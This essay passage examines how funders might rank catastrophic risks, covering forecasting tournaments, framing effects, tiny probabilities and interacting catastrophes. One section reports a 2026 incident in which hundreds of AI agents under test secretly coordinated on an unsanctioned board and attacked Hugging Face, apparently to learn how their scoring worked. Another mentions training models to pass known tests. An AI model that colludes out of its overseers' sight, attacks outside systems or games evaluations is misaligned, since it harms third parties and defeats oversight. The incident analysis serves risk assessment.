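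Neither rule helps much until an event occurs. If the true annual risk is 1%, ten years have a 90% chance of passing without an event, and a forecaster who said 0.1% will then score better on both rules than one who said 1%. A single event does not settle which forecaster was right either. Shortly before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, researchers estimated the chance of a large earthquake nearby at about 0.1%. The earthquake does not prove them wrong, since one in a thousand such forecasts should be followed by an earthquake.

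Proxy scoring lets researchers score forecasters without waiting for the outcome. It rewards them for coming close to a stand-in for the truth, such as the group's median answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a study by Atanasov and colleagues in which proxy scoring made judgments of low-probability events significantly more accurate than introspection did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. In a study of box office revenues, however, estimates were much less accurate when people were rewarded for matching the median than when they were scored against the true revenues, although the questions also differed. Proxy scoring may encourage people to think harder, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares.

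### What the forecasting tournament found

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. All of these were short-term questions on subjects such as AI test scores, bioweapons and renewable energy.

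Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. One reason was that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Always predicting no change scores well on such questions, but it would miss the first catastrophe. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

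Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. One result was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%.

Specialists also give higher estimates of extinction risk from AI, with a median of 3% by 2100 against 0.38% for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so the data do not support concluding that the specialists are probably right about extinction as well. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030.

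Older forecasts give a little more evidence about long-range forecasting. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, on subjects where change is slow and uncommon. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not at predicting changes in national borders. Expertise can therefore help with predicting uncommon events decades ahead, but only in some subjects, and nobody yet knows whether AI catastrophe is one of them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

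### How the question changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. They then asked people from the same sample the same question, but gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and requested answers in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

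The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either change could have caused the effect. One member of their staff expects the effect to be smaller among specialists, most of whom had already thought about the question, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large would still be a factor of 750.

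Estimates of risk also depend on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. In a separate survey, other superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Both answers can be reasonable, because a tenth of humanity is about 80 times as many people as 10 million. But a funder who compared the first figure with the chance that AI kills more than 10 million people would badly underrate nuclear war.

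Changing the forecast period alone can reverse a ranking. In the superforecasters' median forecasts, nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it by 2100.

These effects distort a ranking only if they differ between domains. If a survey's wording makes every probability ten times too high, the domains stay in the same order, although the funder will overestimate what the money achieves. Funders should therefore take all their probabilities from one survey that uses the same wording, threshold and period for every domain, even if they doubt its absolute figures.

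### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI-controlled machinery causes an accident that kills 1,000 people, and a 0.001% chance that an AI-assisted pandemic kills one billion (invented figures). The expected death toll is 100 for the accident and 10,000 for the pandemic. The pandemic accounts for 99% of the expected deaths, although it will almost certainly not happen. Statisticians call harm heavy-tailed when rare extremes account for so much of the total. A funder who counted actual deaths would probably count none, or only those from the accident.

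The pandemic ranks first because its assumed probability is 1 in 100,000. If the true probability were below 1 in 10 million, the accident would rank first. Neither probability is based on an observed frequency, and a change in wording shifted the public's estimates of extinction risk by much more than the factor of 100 between them.

People easily misread very small probabilities of catastrophe. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some physicists calculated that the chance it would destroy the Earth in ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and described this as a safe limit. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that this limit still allowed for 120 expected deaths. A more cautious calculation by another group allowed for 60,000. Kent argued that existing policy on radiation hazards would imply a limit of about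 1 in 10^15 a year, even if future generations were ignored.

Kent also stressed that these figures were upper bounds, not estimates. The physicists had shown that a larger risk would conflict with astronomical evidence such as the survival of the Moon. The true risk could be far lower, and there were strong theoretical reasons to think it was. A funder who treats "less than 0.001%" as "0.001%" in a ranking may overrate a domain by a huge factor.

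The main argument for following expected value despite these problems is that each death matters equally, whatever caused it. A rule that ignored all probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would also give different results depending on how people divided up the hazards. For example, a thousand independent hazards of 1 in 100,000 each add up to about a 1% chance of disaster, but the rule would exclude them all.

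A common objection to ranking projects by expected value is that any project can come first if someone claims it could prevent enough harm. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion future people would save 1,000 in expectation, and few people could tell whether the chance was one in a billion or one in a trillion. Shrinking such estimates towards a prior removes part of their advantage, but the prior for an unprecedented event is also a guess.

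Some funders also dislike the prospect of making no difference. A grant that halved the accident risk would have a 5% chance of preventing the accident, while one that halved the pandemic risk would have only a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing the pandemic. This preference may be reasonable, but it concerns the funder's own role, and people who might die in the pandemic have no reason to share it.

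Whether the preference leads to more deaths in the long run depends on how many such choices there are. If 200,000 funders each faced a separate pandemic risk of this kind, they could expect to prevent one pandemic and save a billion people, whereas preventing accidents would save 10 million. But there are not 200,000 independent pandemic risks of this size, so luck may never average out.

Giving up explicit probabilities does not avoid the problem. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues prioritize warning of systemic risks, even if many warnings prove false. In response, *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) says it is unclear how they can justify so many false alarms without tacitly judging how likely the disasters are. It also concedes that it is unclear how much forecasting training improves such judgments.

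A cautious funder can follow expected value if the ranking would stay the same even if the tiny estimated probability of catastrophe were wrong by a factor of 100. Otherwise, the funder should look for work that also reduces more likely harms. For example, equipment that detects new diseases early would help in a natural epidemic as well as in an AI-assisted one.

### When one risk changes the value of reducing another

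The value of reducing one risk depends partly on the other risks, even when the risks are independent, but rankings usually ignore this. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of extinction, of 20% and 30%. The chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Cutting the first risk from 20% to 19% raises the chance of survival to 0.81 × 0.7, or 56.7%. The one-point cut adds only 0.7 points because 30% of the time the other risk would have caused extinction anyway.

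Without the 30% risk, the same cut would add a full point. So work on each risk becomes more valuable as the other gets smaller. The correction hardly matters for small risks. If the risks in the four-domain example were independent risks of extinction, the correction would change the relative value of any two domains by at most about 3%.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, found a different interaction for catastrophes that leave people alive but poorer. In one example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date.

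If only one of the catastrophes threatened, society would be willing to give up 33% of its consumption to prevent it. If both threatened, it would give up 40% to prevent just one, because people made poor by the other would place more value on what they had left. A second risk therefore makes prevention more valuable here, the opposite of its effect in the extinction example.

At a cost of 35%, preventing either catastrophe therefore looks worthwhile. But society would give up only 60% of its consumption to prevent both, not 80%. After paying to prevent the first, it would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to prevent the second, which is less than the 35% it costs. Society does best by preventing exactly one, even though the two are identical and each passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

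Martin and Pindyck summarise the general result as "benefits add, costs multiply". If *B* is the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and *K* is the cost, both in units of wellbeing rather than money, society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the *B*s) ÷ product of the (1 + *K*)s

In another of their examples, a large catastrophe has a *B* of 1 and a *K* of 0.5, and two smaller ones each have a *B* of 0.6 and a *K* of 0.25.

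| Catastrophes prevented | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The two smaller ones | 1.41 |

A government that could prevent only one of the three catastrophes should choose the large one. If it then continued down the list, it would prevent all three, which is worse than preventing only the two smaller ones. Comparing every combination is the only method sure to find the best set.

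They also applied the formula to seven real hazards, using figures that they call rough and partly speculative. Preventing each hazard was worth more than it cost, but preventing all seven was not the best choice. A moderately risk-averse society should leave out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. A strongly risk-averse society should prevent climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. So people who agree on every probability and cost can still choose to prevent different catastrophes if they differ in how averse they are to risk.

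When projects are few and small relative to the economy, they do not interact in this way, and comparing each project's benefits with its costs works. A funder with $60 million can therefore ignore the result when choosing grants. But governments considering a worldwide limit on AI development that would cost several percent of consumption would have to evaluate it together with their plans for pandemics and climate change.

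### Near misses and other substitutes

Since catastrophes are too rare to count, analysts look for more frequent events that are related to them. A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. In precursor analysis, engineers estimate the chance that each such event would have gone on to become one. The annual risk is then roughly

number of precursors a year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

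Counting precursors can make learning much faster. Suppose each precursor has a 0.1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and one expert expects ten precursors a year while another expects twenty (all figures are invented). Their annual risks are about 1% and 2%, as in the earlier disagreement. If twenty precursors occur independently in the first year, the odds move towards the higher estimate by a factor of 48. Nearly 300 years without a catastrophe would move the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of only 20.

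The 0.1% is the weak point because nobody has observed it. If the true chance is 0.01%, both experts' risks are ten times too high, and nobody could discover this error by counting precursors. Precursors are also ambiguous. If DNA screening stops an attacker who has already got past an AI model's safeguards, the event shows that the safeguards failed and that the screening worked. Analysts will raise the estimated risk if they consider only the failure and lower it if they consider only the success.

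Incident counts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If the number of reported AI incidents doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it twice as much, or a new law may have required companies to report more. Dividing incidents by hours of use corrects for increased use. Random inspections could help correct for changes in reporting by estimating how many incidents go unreported. Even a perfect count could mislead if minor incidents have different causes from major ones, as workplace slips and falls have different causes from explosions.

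Intermediate measures track how well defences work, for example how often attackers get past safeguards or how long a company takes to notice an intrusion. A funder can measure these before and after a grant, so they are the most useful proxies for estimating responsiveness. But companies can improve a measure without improving safety, for example by training a model to refuse the requests in a known test. Researchers can limit this by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly.

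### What one incident can show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack abilities broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers.

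The attack is strong evidence on some questions. It proves that large numbers of agents can coordinate an attack on an outside organisation when their developer believes they are isolated, and that the developer can take a week to identify them. If one expert had put the chance of such an attack in 2026 at 0.1% and another at 20% (invented figures), the attack would multiply the odds in favour of the second expert by 200. It also shows specific things to fix, such as how companies separate agents and monitor traffic leaving a test.

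The incident is much weaker evidence about how often such attacks will happen. The 700 agents shared a message board and probably the same weaknesses, so they do not count as 700 separate incidents. To estimate the rate, analysts would also need to know how many comparable tests ended without an attack. Even then, the rate might not apply to ordinary use, because these agents were in a hacking test.

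A single incident is even weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. Agents trying to cause mass harm might choose more dangerous targets, but the attack does not show how likely such agents are or whether they would succeed. An evaluator also has to decide where to count the incident, because it could belong under both cyberattack and loss of control.

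The attack does not show how far money would reduce the risk, either. If companies can prevent a repeat with better network controls, they may pay for these themselves, and a grant for the same work would add little. In that case, the attack would raise the estimated risk but lower the marginal return on a grant.

### Testing past rankings

A proper test of rankings compares them with what happens afterwards, as the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability does with models' earthquake forecasts. One type of model did well on several measures in a test covering California, and officials later used it in the state's seismic hazard map.

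The scoring method can be biased. Serafini and colleagues proved that a score the Collaboratory had used, which treats forecasters as gamblers betting against one another, does not generally favour the true probabilities. They recommend putting a confidence interval around the difference between two scores, so that researchers can decline to choose between models when there is too little data. Funders would do well to copy this by marking which neighbouring areas in a ranking of research areas are too close to separate.

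The expert rankings of AI risks and research areas are too recent for such a test. The Delphi forecasts run to 2030, so nobody can check them fully before then. The tractability ratings in the survey of 105 research areas can be checked sooner because they covered only the next two years. From 2027, researchers could find the areas that received about $10 million in new funding and ask independent reviewers who had not seen the original scores how far each had advanced.

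Funders can also test older grant decisions by checking whether the funded projects that evaluators rated highest achieved the most per dollar. Comparing funded projects with rejected ones would be misleading, because the money itself helps a project succeed. If the top-rated projects did no better than those that barely qualified, the evaluators' fine distinctions were probably worthless, although the process might still have kept out bad projects. This test would measure papers, careers and safeguards, but not whether they lowered the risk of catastrophe.

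### Comparing the ways of ranking

The table compares four ways to rank domains and gives the top domain under each in the four-domain example, where the information is available.

| Ranking by | What it needs | How it fails | Top domain in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of risk | A probability for each domain, with one threshold and period | Ignores what money can change; the order can depend on the wording, threshold or period | Loss of control |
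| Responsiveness | The fall in risk from 1% more effort | Ignores the size of the risk and the cost of 1% more effort; nobody can observe it directly for a catastrophe | Biological misuse and cyberattack (tied) |
| Marginal return | Size, responsiveness and existing effort | Errors in the three inputs multiply; the top estimate is probably too high | Policy outreach against racing |
| Expert score | Enough specialists in each area, and a stated budget | The points have no fixed unit; specialists rarely learn whether they were right | No scores |

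Size is the easiest of the first three to obtain, since a single survey can provide it for every domain. A government can use it to decide which disasters to prepare for. Responsiveness is more useful to an organisation choosing among defences that cost about the same to improve. Expert scores can cover a hundred areas in a few months, but Cox's critique of scoring grids also applies to them.

Marginal return is the most directly relevant measure for a funder, but also the most prone to error. If estimates of size, responsiveness and existing effort are each typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the combined estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 6.7. A funder would then rank two domains correctly about 80% of the time if their true returns differed tenfold, and about 60% of the time if they differed twofold.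 If the size estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, which is realistic for rare catastrophes, the 80% figure falls to 72%.

These odds are better than a coin toss, but they do not justify precise rankings. An ordering deserves more trust when it rests on figures people can check. In the four-domain example, cyberattack ranks below biological misuse because it already receives ten times as much money, which a funder can verify within weeks. It would stay below even if its risk were four times the assumed level. Outreach ranks above biological misuse by a factor of only 1.5, and that lead depends on how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe and how much a campaign would reduce that likelihood. The funder would learn almost nothing about either from another decade without a catastrophe.
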